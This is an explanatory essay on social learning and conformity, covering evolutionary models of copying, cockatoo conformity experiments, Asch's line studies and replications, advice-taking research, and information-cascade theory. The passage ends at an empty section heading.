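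People call this a paradox because they usually assume that culture helped human beings to flourish. Rogers concluded that if human culture is adaptive, the reason must be something his model leaves out. Following the majority cannot be that reason by itself. As long as pure copiers and pure individual learners coexist in a stable mix, they must have the same fitness, and the individual learners' fitness doesn't depend on how the copiers choose whom to copy.

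### Copying and checking

In *Critical Social Learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) proposed one solution, in which an individual copies first and learns for itself only if the copied behaviour turns out badly.

If all snerdwumps did this, and could tell, without any loss of fitness, whether a behaviour was working, they would all end up doing the right thing. They would need individual learning, which lowers fitness by 0.5, only when the right behaviour had changed. That happens in 10% of generations, since half of all upheavals leave it as it was. Average fitness would be 2 − (0.1 × 0.5) = 1.95, well above 1.5. Checking would be worthwhile as long as it lowered fitness by less than 0.45.

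It is often hardest to check whether a behaviour works when people are most tempted to copy it. Someone who sunbathes because her friends do can't find out for decades whether it was a mistake. Such practices can continue after any original reason for them has gone.

Another solution is to copy selectively, as the people in Henrich and Boyd's simulations did. Suppose a person's own evidence is clear half the time, and is right in 95% of cases when it is clear but only 60% when it isn't. Someone who always relied on it would be right 77.5% of the time. If everyone instead copied a random person whenever their own evidence was unclear, they would all eventually be right 95% of the time in a stable environment. Each of these copiers still contributes good new information half the time, so they are not scroungers.

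### Whose majority?

The discussion so far has assumed that whatever works for one person in a place works for everyone there. Smaldino and Pérez Velilla (2025), in *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning*, drop this assumption. They point out that in parts of the United States, a wealthy white man might get out of a speeding ticket by boldly questioning authority, whereas a poor man from a minority might be arrested for it.

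They simulated a population of two mixed groups, each with its own best behaviour. Everyone carried a visible marker, such as an accent, that indicated their group more or less reliably. Individuals inherited tendencies to rely on copying or on their own error-prone learning, and to ignore people with the other marker. Everyone learned alone at the start of each simulation, and the researchers ran each combination of settings 100 times.

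The further apart the two groups' best behaviours were, the less individuals evolved to copy at random. Reliable markers of group membership made copying worthwhile again, but individuals then also evolved to ignore the other group. Smaldino and Pérez Velilla added conformists, who adopted the middle value of the behaviours they saw. When the groups were of unequal size, conformity served the larger group well. In the smaller group, it did no better than copying at random. Both led to many errors there because most of the people a minority member saw were doing what worked for the larger group. This disadvantage would disappear if members of the minority could easily find one another.

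Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity*, modelled learners who received a hint about whether the people they watched shared their needs. Learners evolved to use the hint if it was reliable enough and people with different needs were common enough. With only two options, a majority of people with the opposite needs is evidence for the other option, and some learners evolved to go against such a majority. But they often followed a majority of similar people more strongly than they avoided a majority of dissimilar people.

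### Popular opinions and average opinions

When behaviour varies along a scale, the meaning of "following the majority" is less obvious. In many models, people move towards the average. Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026), in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, object that nobody may be near the average. If two people say that all the jelly beans in a jar are red and two say that none are, an observer may well suspect that the beans are all one colour and that the four people disagree about what to call it. The average, 50%, is then the least plausible answer.

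Denton and colleagues instead define conformity as a preference for opinions that lie close to other opinions. For each opinion, they add up the distances to its nearest neighbours. Suppose four people estimate a correlation at 0.50, 0.71, 0.75 and 0.90. The distances to the two nearest neighbours add up to 0.46, 0.23, 0.19 and 0.34, so a conformist is most likely to adopt 0.75.

They tested conformity to clusters against averaging on data from an earlier online experiment. Participants estimated correlations from scatter plots, saw up to three other people's estimates and could then revise their own. They fitted the models to the odd-numbered rounds and compared them on nearly 10,000 answers from the even-numbered rounds. On their main measure of fit, conformity to clusters beat averaging in all five versions of the experiment. On one of two alternative measures, the results were mixed.

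In simulations with 100 individuals, conformity to clusters moved the average opinion towards an extreme faster than averaging did, and left the group more polarised. In another set of simulations, the right answer was 0.9 and individuals could replace inaccurate contacts with more accurate ones. The average opinion fell short of 0.9 under every rule, but it was furthest off under conformity, and Denton and colleagues have not established why. Individuals' answers did not affect their survival in these simulations, so the results can't show whether natural selection would favour such conformists.

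Innocenti and Rozzi (2026) did include selection in their simulations for *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection*, and conformists became the most numerous of five types in every setting. Individuals repeatedly received private evidence about an uncertain event, such as whether a company would do well. Conformists treated each piece of evidence as weak or strong, depending on which brought their belief closer to the population's average. Individuals with inaccurate beliefs were more likely to drop out, and newcomers of random types replaced them.

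Staying near the average protected the conformists from large errors, and the steady loss of inaccurate people kept the average near the truth. The conformists were at a disadvantage only when the outcome was close to certain, because the average was then too cautious. They also kept using their own evidence, so they depended on the crowd much less than someone who simply adopts a popular answer.

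### Young cockatoos

Biologists can estimate f in real animals. In *Wild parrots exhibit age-dependent conformity when learning about novel food*, Penndorf, Barrett and colleagues (2026) offered almonds in their shells, dyed red or blue, to sulphur-crested cockatoos at five roosts in Sydney. They first trained two birds at one roost to eat red almonds and two at another to eat blue ones. At a third roost, with no trained birds, the cockatoos left the almonds alone for three days. On the fourth day, a young female arrived from another roost, where she had seen birds eating the almonds, and began to eat them. Others joined in within ten minutes. In all, 349 birds learned to eat the almonds.

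That shows social learning, but not conformity. To test for conformity, the researchers compared each bird's choice of colour with other birds' choices in the previous minute. The average estimates of f were 1.67 for young females and 1.95 for young males, against 1.14 for adult females and 0.89 for adult males. If 70% of recent choices were red, the formula would give a young male an 84% chance of choosing red and an adult male a 68% chance. These estimates are uncertain, with a 92% probability that f was above 1 for young males and an 86% probability for young females.

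Penndorf and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits the models well. Young cockatoos move between roosts more often than adults and probably know less about the local food, so they have more to gain from the majority's experience. But the two colours were equally good to eat, so the experiment can't show that conforming benefited the young birds. Conforming also didn't keep local traditions going. The cockatoos generally preferred red, and the birds trained on blue began eating red almonds on the first day.

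### Uniformity without copying

Animals often behave more alike in a group than when tested alone. Dubois (2026) shows in *The illusion of conformity* that this can happen without copying, although biologists commonly take it as a sign of conformity. In the model, animals live in groups of five to twenty, and each has a level of exploration between 0 and 1. Exploring more gets an animal a larger share of the food, but it uses energy and leaves less time to watch for predators, which are also more likely to attack animals that stand out. At each of 80 steps, every animal tries exploring slightly more and slightly less, then keeps whichever level benefits it most, without observing what the others do.

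Dubois ran 100 groups under each of 972 sets of conditions. On average, all members ended up behaving alike in about 95% of groups. In 28%, they also settled close to the group's original average, as they might have if they had been conforming to one another. Sometimes the original average happened to be near the best level for that environment. In other cases, standing out was so dangerous that groups in identical environments settled on different levels, each near its own starting point. This happened mostly when predators were common and escaping them took a lot of energy. When the animals could change their behaviour only a little, differences usually persisted, and just 10% of groups settled on their original average.

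A stronger test plots an individual's chance of adopting a behaviour against how common the behaviour is. Conformist transmission produces an S-shaped curve, which lies below the straight line of unbiased copying when the behaviour is rare and above it when the behaviour is common. Some researchers argued that this test fails too, because simulated individuals who simply preferred one of two behaviours also produced S-shaped curves.

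Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018), in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, traced those curves to the way the critics had set up their simulations. Every run began with an even split, and the critics then pooled runs in which everyone preferred A with runs in which everyone preferred B. Each kind of run gave a straight line, and together the two lines looked like an S. When Smaldino and colleagues varied the starting split, the S disappeared. Aplin later worked on the cockatoo study, which relies on such curves, so she has a stake in the argument, but it is easy to check by rerunning the simulations.

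Even a genuine S-shaped curve doesn't show why individuals favour the common behaviour. The cockatoos' dispenser gave out red almonds on one side and blue on the other. A young bird might have chosen the popular colour because food that many others are eating is probably safe, or because it wanted to feed next to other birds, and the curve would look the same either way.

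## How much do people actually follow others?

People can follow others too much or too little, but few experiments can detect both. When experimenters arrange for a group to be wrong, they can only detect following too much, because anyone who ignores the group gets a perfect score. To detect following too little, they need a task in which other people's choices are useful to know. The results seem to conflict, since people often give in to a group that is plainly wrong, yet make too little use of people who could help them.

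### Asch's lines

Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, seated a male student in a classroom with about seven confederates for what Asch described as a test of visual judgement. In each of eighteen rounds, the experimenter put up one card with a single vertical line and another with three, and the group took turns calling out which of the three matched the single line. The student sat second to last, so he heard nearly everyone else before he spoke. In twelve of the rounds, the confederates all chose the same wrong line, which was between three-quarters of an inch and an inch and three-quarters too long or too short. In the other six, including the first two, they answered correctly so that the student would trust them. They did not argue with him or act surprised at his answers.

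Asch's line-judging task was easy. When 37 students wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, 35 of them made no mistakes on the twelve critical rounds, and the overall error rate was under 1%. Another 123 students heard a group unanimously give the wrong answer in those rounds, and they answered wrongly 36.8% of the time. Twenty-nine of the 123, or 24%, never gave in, and six gave in every time.

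Few students behaved like the average. About half went along with the group three times or fewer, while the 35 who did so at least eight times made 62% of all the errors. Asch also found little sign that students who resisted at first gave in later, or that those who gave in early began to resist.

### Allies, numbers and privacy

In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Asch described how students' errors changed with the number of people opposing them. A single opponent made almost no difference, with errors at 3.6%. Two opponents raised the figure to 13.6% and three to 31.8%. It then stayed between 31% and 37% for groups of up to fifteen. If the students had treated each answer as separate evidence, fifteen opponents should have moved them more than three. But many suspected that the others were "sheep" following whoever spoke first, in which case the extra answers added little evidence.

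One ally who gave the right answers cut errors to about a quarter of their usual level. The ally gave students evidence for the right line and also company in disagreeing. Asch separated these effects by using a dissenter who chose a line even further from the truth than the majority's. Errors still fell to 9%, though this dissenter gave no support to the right answer. Perhaps he made disagreeing less embarrassing, or perhaps he made the students doubt the group's judgment of lines.

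The effect of an ally could disappear quickly. In one version, the ally gave correct answers for six rounds and then joined the majority. The student's errors then rose to about the level of students who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean.

Asch also had fourteen students, who arrived "late", write their answers down while the others continued to call theirs out. Errors fell to 12.5%, about a third of the level for spoken answers. The written answers were not completely private, since all but one of the students assumed that the experimenter would compare them with the group's. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the sample was small and because partitions and buttons reduced errors by only about a sixth in Deutsch and Gerard's version of the task. Still, much of the yielding seems to have depended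 on the group being able to hear the student's answers.

### The experiment in Bern

The subjects in Asch's experiment were white American men in the 1950s, so other people may not behave the same way. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated it in 2021 with 202 students in Bern, 61% of them women. Each student sat with five confederates, who gave wrong answers in six of ten rounds. The students went along with the wrong answers 33% of the time. The average across 44 earlier close replications, most of them with male American students, was 25%. Later studies found 25% in Japan and 35% in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

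The figure for Bern may include some students who simply misjudged the lines. Several of the lines were deliberately close in length, and Franzen and Mader did not test a separate group of people who each judged them alone. The students made almost no errors when the confederates were right, but this doesn't show how well they could judge the lines unaided, because they had just heard the correct answer.

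Half of the students earned an extra Swiss franc for each correct answer. Their error rate was 25%, so the small payment reduced conformity but did not eliminate it. Franzen and Mader leave open whether a larger payment would eliminate it.

Earlier evidence on how payment affects conformity has been described as contradictory, but much of it makes sense if people who are paid to be accurate think harder about whether the group is worth following. In a study by Baron and colleagues, a $20 prize for the best eyewitnesses cut conformity by about half when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. Bhanot and Williamson showed people the most popular answer to trivia questions, and people chose it more often when a correct answer earned them more. A popular answer is often a good guide on a hard question, but it is less useful when people can see the answer for themselves, as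 Asch's students could when they compared lines.

Franzen and Mader also asked the Bern students five political questions, with the confederates answering yes in some groups and no in others. When the confederates supported more power for trade unions, 72% of students did too, compared with 29% when the confederates opposed it. Support for giving citizens more liberties was 81% when the confederates favored it and 33% when they opposed it. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points.

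This figure and the result for the lines measure different things, although Franzen and Mader find them strikingly close. The 33% is how often people followed a wrong group instead of giving the correct answer. The 38 points are the difference between students whom confederates pushed towards yes and students whom they pushed towards no. If both pushes were equally strong, each moved only about 19% of the students. Many students may also have had no firm opinion on such general questions, and all of them answered aloud, so the experiment doesn't show how many changed their minds.

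### Did most people conform?

Three-quarters of the students in Asch's experiments gave in at least once, but nearly two-thirds of all the answers were correct. Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, argues that social psychologists usually teach a gloomy version of these results. He puts the share of independent answers at roughly 68% (it was 63% in the 1956 series) and thinks the same data could support the lesson that many people resist. A similar complaint appears in a British Psychological Society article about Richard Griggs's survey of twenty American introductory textbooks.

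Lönnqvist also counted pages in three widely used textbooks. Chapters on what he classed as negative topics took up about four times as much space as those on helping and cooperation. This is weak evidence about how textbooks treat Asch, because he measured only chapter length. He also counted conformity as a negative topic, along with prejudice and aggression, although following others is often sensible.

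In Asch's line experiments, the group raised the error rate from under 1%, when people answered alone, to more than a third. The independent answers also deserve attention, and Asch thought so too. He reported that the lines themselves had more influence than the majority did, and he warned readers against overly pessimistic conclusions. But a textbook that left out the increase in errors would be more misleading than one that left out the independent answers.

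### Taking advice

We can't tell from Asch's design whether people listen to others enough, because listening never helped. Psychologists who study advice use a different task, in which a participant estimates a quantity, sees another participant's estimate and then gives a second answer. The experimenters usually pay for accuracy, and nobody has to answer in front of a group.

Suppose a man guesses that a cathedral tower is 60 metres high, learns that someone else guessed 100 metres, and changes his answer to 72. Researchers calculate how much weight he gave the advice as follows:

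weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

His weight is 12/40, or 0.3. Ignoring the advice would give a weight of 0, and adopting it completely would give 1. If he has no reason to think either of them is the better judge, he should answer 80 metres, which gives a weight of 0.5. Some participants are better judges than their advisers, but this can't be true on average when both come from the same pool. An average weight well below 0.5 is therefore a sign of egocentric discounting, which means giving one's own judgement more weight than someone else's equally reliable judgement.

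In *Social information use and social information waste*, Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021) reviewed experiments on adults that used advice-taking and four other kinds of task. They found 45 studies in which people used social information too little and 4 in which they used it too much, though the exact counts vary slightly with how one treats ambiguous cases. In 40 advice-taking experiments, the average weight of advice was below 0.5 in at least one condition, usually the basic one. In another study, 20 of 55 participants always refused to look at free information about other people's choices, even though it would have helped them.

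A tally of 45 to 4 leaves little doubt about the general direction of the bias, but it doesn't show how large the bias is. Morin and colleagues looked for studies that reported a bias in either direction, and left out some that might have contained one but didn't mention it. They say the review is not a quantitative proof.

Discounting another person's estimate a little also does little harm. If two people's errors are independent and equally large on average, giving both estimates equal weight reduces the typical error by 29%. Giving the other person's estimate a weight of only 0.3 still reduces it by 24%.

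When there are more people to learn from, giving their estimates too little weight loses more accuracy. In *Strategies for integrating disparate social information*, Molleman, Tump and colleagues (2020) showed 95 Americans pictures of groups of animals for six seconds and asked them to estimate the number of animals. The participants then saw three other people's estimates and could revise their own. Someone who gave all four estimates equal weight would move 75% of the way towards the average of the other three, but participants moved between 28% and 42% of the way on average, depending on how the estimates were spread out. With four independent and equally good judges, moving 75% of the way would halve the typical error, but moving 28% to 42% would reduce it by only about 26% to 37%.

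People changed their estimates least when one of the three others nearly agreed with them, even though the average of the three was just as far from their own estimate as in other cases. Asch's ally had a similar effect, but here nobody had to face a group. So the ally may have saved the student from embarrassment and also made it easier to dismiss everyone who disagreed.

### Why people discount advice

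The participants in the animal experiment were able to average estimates, and they gave one estimate too much weight only when it was their own. When Molleman and colleagues hid the picture and showed them four other people's estimates, the participants' answers were close to the average of the four.

Morin and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers gave participants someone else's estimate and told them it was theirs. The participants favoured it, although they had no reasons for it. This counts against the explanation that people favour their own opinions because they know the reasons for them and not for other people's. It also counts against the idea that people simply stay close to the first number they think of. The habit isn't peculiar to Western individualists, since researchers have found it in Japan and China as well.

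People seem to follow others less as they grow up. In one experiment in *Social influence in adolescence as a double-edged sword* (2022), ten-year-olds gave another person's estimate about as much weight as their own. Twenty-year-olds gave it a quarter as much.

Another possibility is that adults consider information from other people riskier. Cruz y Celis Peniche (2026), in *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information in lab studies*, tested this with 240 British adults, who learned how well two crops paid. Some chose a crop and saw what it earned, while others chose a farmer to copy and saw what the farmer earned, with the same payoffs for everyone. Participants then chose repeatedly between the crop they thought was better and a guaranteed sum. Those who had learned from farmers were not significantly more cautious, but they had seen the farmers' actual earnings,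 so they had little to distrust. People may well be more suspicious of a stranger's guess about the height of a tower, which comes with no such evidence.

### Going against one's own evidence

To study information cascades, economists designed games in which players guess which of two urns the experimenter has picked. One urn contains two red balls for every blue one, and the other contains two blue balls for every red one. The experimenter picks secretly and at random. Players take turns to look privately at one ball from the chosen urn, put it back and announce their guess. Each player hears the earlier guesses but doesn't see the earlier balls. The games are also a good measure of how readily people go against their own evidence.

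Suppose the first two players guess the mostly blue urn and the third draws a red ball. If the first two both drew blue, the odds on the mostly blue urn are (2 × 2)/2, or 2 to 1, so the third player should also guess blue. In general, a player who wants to win should guess against their own ball whenever the odds that it is misleading are above 1 to 1.

In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) combined 13 such experiments and counted how often players in each situation would have won by contradicting their own evidence, so he didn't have to assume that the earlier players had reasoned well. The average player contradicted their own evidence only when the odds against it were higher than about 2 to 1. When following the others was the better choice, most players didn't follow them. In those cases, players won 53% of what was available, according to Weizsäcker's earlier working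 paper, hardly more than they would have won by tossing a coin.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected to how Weizsäcker had worked out the odds. Suppose a fair coin decides which urn to use, but by chance it selects the mostly red one in 13 rounds out of 20. Someone estimating the odds from those results would start by giving the mostly red urn a 65% chance. The players know the coin is fair, so they correctly start from 50%, but they would look mistaken by comparison. The colors of the balls drawn can also differ from the true odds by chance, with the same effect. They simulated players who judged the odds correctly but sometimes chose carelessly. By Weizsäcker's method, even these simulated players seemed too attached to their own evidence.

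They then repeated his analysis on a dataset that was about 95% the same, using the true probabilities for the urns and balls and estimating only how the players behaved.

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of one's own evidence being wrong at which the average player contradicts it | 68% | 61% |
| How often players followed others when they should have | 44% | 60% |

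A smaller bias remains. The average player needs odds of about 1.6 to 1 before following others against their own evidence. Players chose correctly 92% of the time when they should have trusted their own evidence and 60% of the time when they should have followed others. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues cite their own experiment, with almost 20,000 decisions, in which the bias nearly vanished.

They conclude that people are moderately successful at learning from others. Players earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned in cases where they should have followed others, and 93% in cases where they should have trusted themselves. These percentages overstate how well players chose, because guessing already earns a lot. If the best choice wins 65% of the time, someone who chooses by tossing a coin will earn 77% as much as someone who always makes the best choice.

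### When people copy more

People can give others too little weight overall and still give them more weight at the right times. In *The evolutionary basis of human social learning* (2012), Morgan, Rendell and colleagues used several computer tasks to test nine predictions from evolutionary theory. People relied on others more when they were unsure of themselves, the task was difficult or learning alone cost more. They also copied more when there were more people to copy and when those people agreed with one another.

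In *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty* (2025), participants gave another person an average weight of 0.37. This weight was higher when participants were uncertain, and rose with the other person's confidence. The two experiments in *Neural correlates of Bayesian social belief updating in the medial prefrontal cortex* (2025) found the same pattern. Although participants strongly tended to discount the other person, they could give that person more weight than themselves when they were unsure and the other person was confident.

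Agreement is also better evidence that people know something when there are more options, because people who are guessing will seldom agree when there are many answers to choose from. Suppose each person, including you, knows the answer 20% of the time and otherwise guesses at random. If there are two options and three people independently choose the one you didn't, they have a 69% chance of being right and you have a 31% chance. If there are ten options and all three choose the same one, different from yours, their chance is 79% and yours is 6%.

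Michael Muthukrishna, Thomas Morgan and Joseph Henrich asked 101 people to pick out the longest of several lines, told them what others had chosen and paid them for good performance. According to *Majority rule* (2015), a news release from the University of British Columbia about the study, people copied the majority more when there were more options. People with higher IQs copied less overall, but were more willing than others to follow the majority when they were unsure.

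In *Majority rules* (2019), Hugo Mercier and Olivier Morin reviewed research on how people respond to majorities. The few relevant experiments suggested that people take proper account of whether a majority is competent and well-meaning. People sometimes weighed a majority's size well and sometimes ignored it, and they did not always notice when its members' opinions came from a shared source. They usually gave too much weight to their own opinion.

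### How people can both yield and discount

Part of the apparent conflict comes from how experimenters score answers. Suppose a woman always moves 30% of the way towards what other people tell her. If a group insists that a 10-inch line is 14 inches long, she says 11.2 inches and looks like a conformist. If an equally good judge disagrees with her about the height of a tower, she again moves 30% of the way and looks stubborn, because she should have moved 50%.

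How much people follow others also depends on whether the group hears their answers. Asch's students had to contradict a group to its face, while most people in advice experiments do not. Under normative influence, a person may agree aloud but still discount the group's opinion in private. Asch's results fit this explanation, since far fewer answers were wrong when students wrote them down instead of saying them aloud.

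Even those students may have given the group's answers too little weight. Suppose a student thinks that everyone in the room, including him, independently judges such lines correctly 99% of the time. If just two others choose the same different line, he should be more than 99% sure that he is mistaken. Asch's fourteen students heard roughly seven people agree, yet wrote down the wrong answer only one time in eight.

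The students who resisted may have had good reason. A difference of an inch between two lines in plain view is hard to misjudge, so a student might have thought it more likely that the others were copying one another, had misunderstood the task or were playing a trick, as in fact they were. A person who distrusts a suspiciously unanimous group is using social information well, though an experimenter who took the group's answers at face value would say he was wasting it.

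Concern for reputation doesn't always lead people to conform. Hanson, in *The Wisdom Of Others*, points out that copying can make people look unsure of their own judgement, so someone who wants to seem confident may stick to their own view. Yet some of the students who stood firm against the group in Asch's experiments told him they had come to believe the majority was right, but thought it was their duty to report what they saw.

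## How can many sensible people copy one another into error?

Asch's groups gave wrong answers because he had told them to. A group can also go wrong when nobody is lying, nobody cares about being liked and everyone reasons correctly. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently showed how this can happen. The second paper's title gave information cascades their name.

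Both papers assume that other people's choices don't change what an option is worth. For example, the number of people who board a tram doesn't affect whether it goes to the castle. The assumption fails in a bank run, because each withdrawal makes the bank less safe.

### The first three people

Suppose visitors to the castle now reach the square one at a time. Each studies the map alone and reads it correctly 60% of the time. They can see which tram everyone before them boarded, but not how those people read the map. Anyone who thinks the two trams are equally likely to be the right one tosses a coin.

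Ines arrives first. She has only the map to go on, so she boards the tram that looks right to her, and everyone after her can work out from her choice how she read the map.

Jonas comes second. If he reads the map as Ines did, he boards the same tram. If he reads it the other way, the two readings cancel out and he tosses his coin.

Kira comes third. If Ines and Jonas took different trams, Jonas must have read the map differently from Ines, so their readings cancel out. Kira is then in Ines's position and goes by her own reading. The fourth visitor will be in Jonas's position and the fifth in Kira's.

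Suppose that Ines and Jonas both took tram A. Ines must have read A. Jonas probably did too, but he may have read B and followed her because of the coin toss. His choice therefore multiplies the odds on A by only 8/7, the same as the choice of a visitor who copies half the time, while hers multiplies them by 1.5. Together they make the odds 12 to 7, or about 63%. If Kira reads B, the odds fall to 8 to 7, or 53%, so she should still board A. If she reads A, she has even more reason to board it. By the same reasoning, she should board tram B if the first two both took B.

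Kira would have boarded tram A whatever she had read, so her choice gives the fourth visitor no new evidence. The fourth visitor faces the same decision she did and makes the same choice, and so does everyone after. The hundredth visitor sees that ninety-nine people have taken tram A, but should still be only 63% sure that it goes to the castle.

### How often the crowd is wrong

Let p be the chance that a visitor reads the map correctly. The first two visitors can both end up on the wrong tram in two ways. Both may misread the map, which has probability (1 − p)². Or Ines may misread it and Jonas may read it correctly but follow her because of his coin toss, which has probability p(1 − p)/2. The total probability is (1 − p)(2 − p)/2.

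The first two take different trams with probability p(1 − p), and the process then starts again with the third visitor. If W is the chance that the visitors end up in a wrong cascade, then

W = (1 − p)(2 − p)/2 + p(1 − p)W

and solving for W gives

W = (1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

The last column of this table gives Condorcet's benchmark, a majority vote among people who choose independently.

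| Chance that each person is right | One person alone is wrong | The group ends in a wrong cascade | A majority of eleven is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | under 0.1% |

Each visitor is right to follow the others, because an error rate of 37% is better than one of 40%. But the evidence of a whole crowd could reduce errors much further. In an early version of *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2024), a review of later research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer, Welch and Omer Tamuz calculate that a group like this never achieves even half of the possible improvement over one person's judgement, however accurate its members are. When each member is right 60% of the time, the group achieves about 8% of that improvement.

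Cascades also start quickly. One fails to start only if each successive pair of visitors splits, and the chance of that happening five times in a row is less than one in a thousand. The order in which people arrive therefore matters a lot. If the first four visitors read A, A, B and B, everyone takes tram A, but if the same four arrive in the opposite order, everyone takes tram B.

Banerjee gives a more extreme example with two neighbouring restaurants. People start out thinking there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is better. Of 100 people, 99 then receive a private signal in favour of B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels out the first person's, so she relies on the initial odds and goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. The same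 is true of everyone after that, so all 100 eat at the worse restaurant.

### The harm to people further back

If each visitor had called out their reading of the map before boarding, the crowd would almost certainly have found the castle. Some people would still have boarded a tram they thought was wrong from their own reading, but later visitors would have heard that reading. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch point out that, until a cascade starts, a group that can see everyone's evidence behaves just like one that sees only actions. After that, the group that sees the evidence keeps learning and will eventually change course if it is wrong, while the group that sees only actions stops learning and keeps making the same choice.

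Banerjee calls the harm a follower does to later people a "herd externality". An externality is a harm or benefit to someone other than the person who causes it. When Kira ignores her own reading of the map and boards tram A, she raises her chance of being right from 47% to 53%, but everyone behind her loses the benefit of what she saw.

Banerjee shows that people who didn't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices. Suppose the first eleven visitors chose separately and everyone after them could see those choices. Each of the eleven would be right 60% of the time, at most about three percentage points less than if they could copy. Later visitors could follow the majority of the eleven and be right 75% of the time instead of 63%. Among 111 visitors, the average number on the wrong tram would fall from about 41 to 29 or fewer.

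A slightly better-informed leader can make a crowd less accurate. If Ines were right 61% of the time and everyone else 60%, Jonas and everybody after him should follow her, however they read the map themselves. The whole crowd would then be right 61% of the time, compared with 63% if Ines were no better than the rest. The reviewers mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some courts still do.

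People who stick to their own evidence, on the other hand, help those who choose after them. Jonas thinks the trams are equally likely, so he loses nothing by following his own reading instead of tossing a coin. If everyone in his position did so, the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from 37% to 31%. Experimenters have found that players in the urn games are reluctant to override their own evidence. This reluctance is less wasteful than it looks, because later players learn more from someone who acts on their own evidence.

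### Why cascades can break easily

In this model, a thousand people on tram A are no stronger evidence than the first two. Suppose somebody publicly announces that B is the castle tram, and everyone knows that this person is right 55% of the time. The announcement is weaker evidence than a single reading of the map, but it is enough to make the next visitor go by her own reading, which breaks the cascade. A new one will probably start soon.

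A cascade of copying gets no stronger as it grows, because people who join it add no information. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that this could explain why fashions sometimes collapse for no obvious reason. By contrast, if people conformed because they feared punishment, the habit would normally become harder to break as more people joined.

Occasional public information can make people much more likely to settle on the right choice. In one calculation, each person's private evidence is right 75% of the time, and the thousandth person ends up in the right cascade 81% of the time. If an average of one new piece of public evidence, no more accurate than one person's private evidence, arrives during the sequence, the figure rises to 86%. With an average of ten pieces, it rises to 98%.

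Once a cascade has started, new public information can only help, because people's choices no longer reveal what they know. But weak information released at the beginning can do harm because, like the slightly better-informed Ines, it can start a cascade before anyone has acted on their own evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that health authorities should hesitate before publicising sketchy early findings, such as those on the benefits of oat bran.

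### Stronger evidence

Cascades depend on a limit to how strong anyone's private evidence can be. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that without such a limit, a group choosing between two options will eventually settle on the right one. For example, however many people have boarded the wrong tram, someone who used to drive it will eventually arrive and take the other one, and the people behind her will infer that she had a very good reason.

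Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledge in their review that nobody could tell from data whether extremely strong evidence is very rare or nonexistent. The practical difference is also small if the former driver is unlikely to turn up for years.

Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) show in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* that when there is no limit to how strong private evidence can be, the total number of people who choose wrongly is certain to be finite, but its average can be infinite because a few wrong herds last an enormously long time. This can happen even when strong evidence is fairly common. In one of their examples, one person in a hundred has private evidence that makes them at least 99% sure of one option, and another one in a hundred is at least that sure of the other, but the average number of mistakes is infinite.

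They then imagine a well-meaning planner who sees everyone's choices and decides what to reveal to each new person. For a broad class of cases in which the average is infinite, no such policy makes it finite. People given precise information about earlier choices rely on it and stop using their own evidence, while those given vague information use their own evidence but make more mistakes. Payments for going against the crowd can solve the problem. The planner must be able to keep offering substantial payments without limit, but people would claim them so rarely that the expected cost could be as small as the planner liked.

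Smith and Sørensen's result concerns a world with only two possible states. *Herding with Multiple States* (Chen, 2026) shows that with three or more, whether a group learns can depend on what its members believed at the start. In one example, investors decide whether to buy an asset that may be underpriced, fairly priced or overpriced. Buying is right if the asset is underpriced or overpriced, in the latter case because investors can profit from the bubble. Private evidence can point very strongly to either extreme but not to a fair price, so with some starting beliefs everyone keeps buying forever, even if the price is fair. If investors can also sell a small amount, they learn the right choice from any starting belief, because those who think the asset overpriced now act differently from those who think it underpriced, and their choices reveal more.

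### Finer choices and visible results

Kira's choice reveals nothing because she can only take one tram or the other. Suppose she also wrote down how sure she was that A was right. She would write 72% if she had read A and 53% if she had read B, so the fourth visitor would know what she had seen. Cascades don't start when people can adjust their actions to match small differences in belief and others can see those actions exactly.

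Adding more options doesn't always help. The review gives the example of a scale that stops at 75%. Once people are confident enough, they all choose 75% whatever their own evidence, and a cascade can start there. Adding a single compromise option can also make matters worse if people settle on it early and stop using what they know.

Seeing how earlier choices turned out is often a better safeguard. If the first visitors phone to say they have reached a car park instead of a castle, nobody else will follow them. But people learn only about options that someone has tried. The review describes a case in which one option is worth either 1 or −1 and another is worth either 2 or −2. If the first turns out to be worth 1 and the second looks unpromising, everyone may go on choosing the first and never discover that the second is worth 2.

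Bikhchandani and colleagues' 1992 paper describes a village in New Mexico where farmers adopted a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old variety. The share of growers using it rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 because the villagers decided that it tasted worse. The economists offer this as a possible wrong cascade that corrected itself, but the villagers could equally have tried something that looked good and found that they didn't like it.

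People also rarely see everyone who chose before them. *Informative Imitation* (2026) considers people who observe a limited number of predecessors and can't tell how long a herd has lasted. Copying by uninformed people can then make a herd more informative. One likely reason is that if uninformed people nearly always join in, a herd will usually break only when someone has evidence against it, so a herd that is still going has survived some testing.

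### A limit on large networks

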